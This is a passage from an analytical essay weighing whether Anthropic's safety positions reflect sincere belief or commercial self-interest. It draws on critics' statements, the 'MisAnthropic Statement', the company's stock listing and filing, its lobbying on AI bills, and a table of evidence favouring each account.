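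Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She also complained that its policies had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as chatbots' errors. Her second criticism partly undercuts the first, because ordinary customers encounter errors every day and pandemics hardly ever, so a company that wanted only to reassure them would have put errors first.

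### The MisAnthropic Statement and the listing

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publicised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short attack on the company. The statement charges that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it weakens its pledges, lobbies for "self-serving regulation" and races to build AI that improves itself. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

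The signatories come from camps that seldom agree. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares want AI development to slow down or stop, while Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz want it to speed up. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct competitor. Two Nobel laureates and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed. Some signatories have a commercial reason to damage Anthropic, but most do not, and they share no single interest.

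Their agreement is narrower than it looks, because "self-serving regulation" can refer to opposite faults. The Center for AI Safety means regulation that is too weak. According to Exame, the center says that Anthropic resisted three bills (SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the AEGIS Act) and supports rules it can already meet while opposing those that would limit its plans. Sacks and other opponents of regulation use similar words for rules that are too strict. Soares and Verdon also disagree about whether the danger is real, so they cannot both mean that Anthropic is ignoring a real threat.

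The Center's account of the bills is also selective, omitting that Amodei told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and that Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has criticised Anthropic, declined to sign because he found the text too strong. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that some organisations agreed in private but feared for their relationships or funding, which suggests that criticising Anthropic is risky too.

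Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. In its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the company described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as a possible competitive advantage. Anthropic's leaders say this same process could escape human control. Because a company is legally liable for misleading statements in such a filing, the filing is better evidence of how Anthropic sees its business than an essay would be.

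Amodei's proposed speed limit would slow that cycle, though a limit on every developer would leave Anthropic's lead intact. Anthropic has also partly protected its mission from shareholders. An independent trust can elect most of the board even after the listing, and the company's legal form requires directors to balance profit against a public purpose. The trust has not yet had to use its power publicly against shareholders' wishes.

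### Why belief and interest are hard to separate

People who feared AI founded several of the companies that now lead. Altman and Musk had both published warnings before they started OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. People who took advanced AI seriously early were more likely both to worry about it and to build it first. That alone would produce a split between leading and lagging firms over safety rules, even if nobody at any company had thought about a competitor's compliance costs.

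Success then gives people reasons to believe their company ought to win. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible development is possible and others have to match it. He told Calvin that the method is "hugely more effective" when the company using it is at the frontier. On this theory, revenue, chips and market share all contribute to safety, so nothing that makes Anthropic richer can count as evidence against its sincerity. The Mint opinion column *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* calls this "unfalsifiable circular logic". The theory could still be true, but outsiders cannot test it by watching the company pursue its own advantage.

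Safety is also a selling point. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic answered Coxon by claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", which both defends and promotes the company. But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that by July the company's positions had strained its relations with developers, policymakers and partners.

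Observers disagree about whether Anthropic's safety concerns are sincere. Yann LeCun, while still at Meta, accused Anthropic and similar companies of using questionable studies to frighten legislators into shutting out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate claims that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti cites, agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely concerned, but thought the company benefited by making the problem look manageable, which made it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

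### Observations that fit only one account

Most of the record fits both accounts. The table lists the observations that clearly favour one, with the best reply open to the other.

| Observation | Account it favours | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders wrote about AI accidents in 2016 | Belief | The paper did not ask for rules |
| Anthropic's staff signed the July letter at three times OpenAI's rate | Belief | Their chief executive signed too |
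| Employees backed SB 1047 while their firms opposed it | Belief | They were few, and some had already left |
| Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | Belief | The publicity brought in customers |
| Andreessen Horowitz fought laws that exempted most of its start-ups | Belief | It also has stakes in companies the laws cover |
| OpenAI opposed SB 1047, despite Altman's 2015 call for regulation | Self-interest | Altman had become less worried |
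| Anthropic made its pledge to delay depend on having a lead | Self-interest | Stopping alone might not reduce the danger |
| Anthropic's leaked bill made dangerous models hard to block | Self-interest | Anthropic distrusted the administration |

The leaked bill supports the self-interest explanation but not the rival-cost one, because its high bar for blocking models protected every developer. No row shows a company asking for a rule that could be explained only by a wish to burden its rivals.

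Anthropic's revised pledge may eventually supply a better test. The company says it will consider a delay when it is ahead and the risk is material, and in late November it ranked first on one of the two main indexes. If it found such a risk and stopped while it was ahead, it would give up revenue that a company interested only in profit would keep. Self-interest would be the more natural explanation if it found the risk but decided that its lead was no longer "significant". Anthropic itself judges both the risk and its lead, so outsiders could check those judgements only through the embedded evaluators it has promised to admit.
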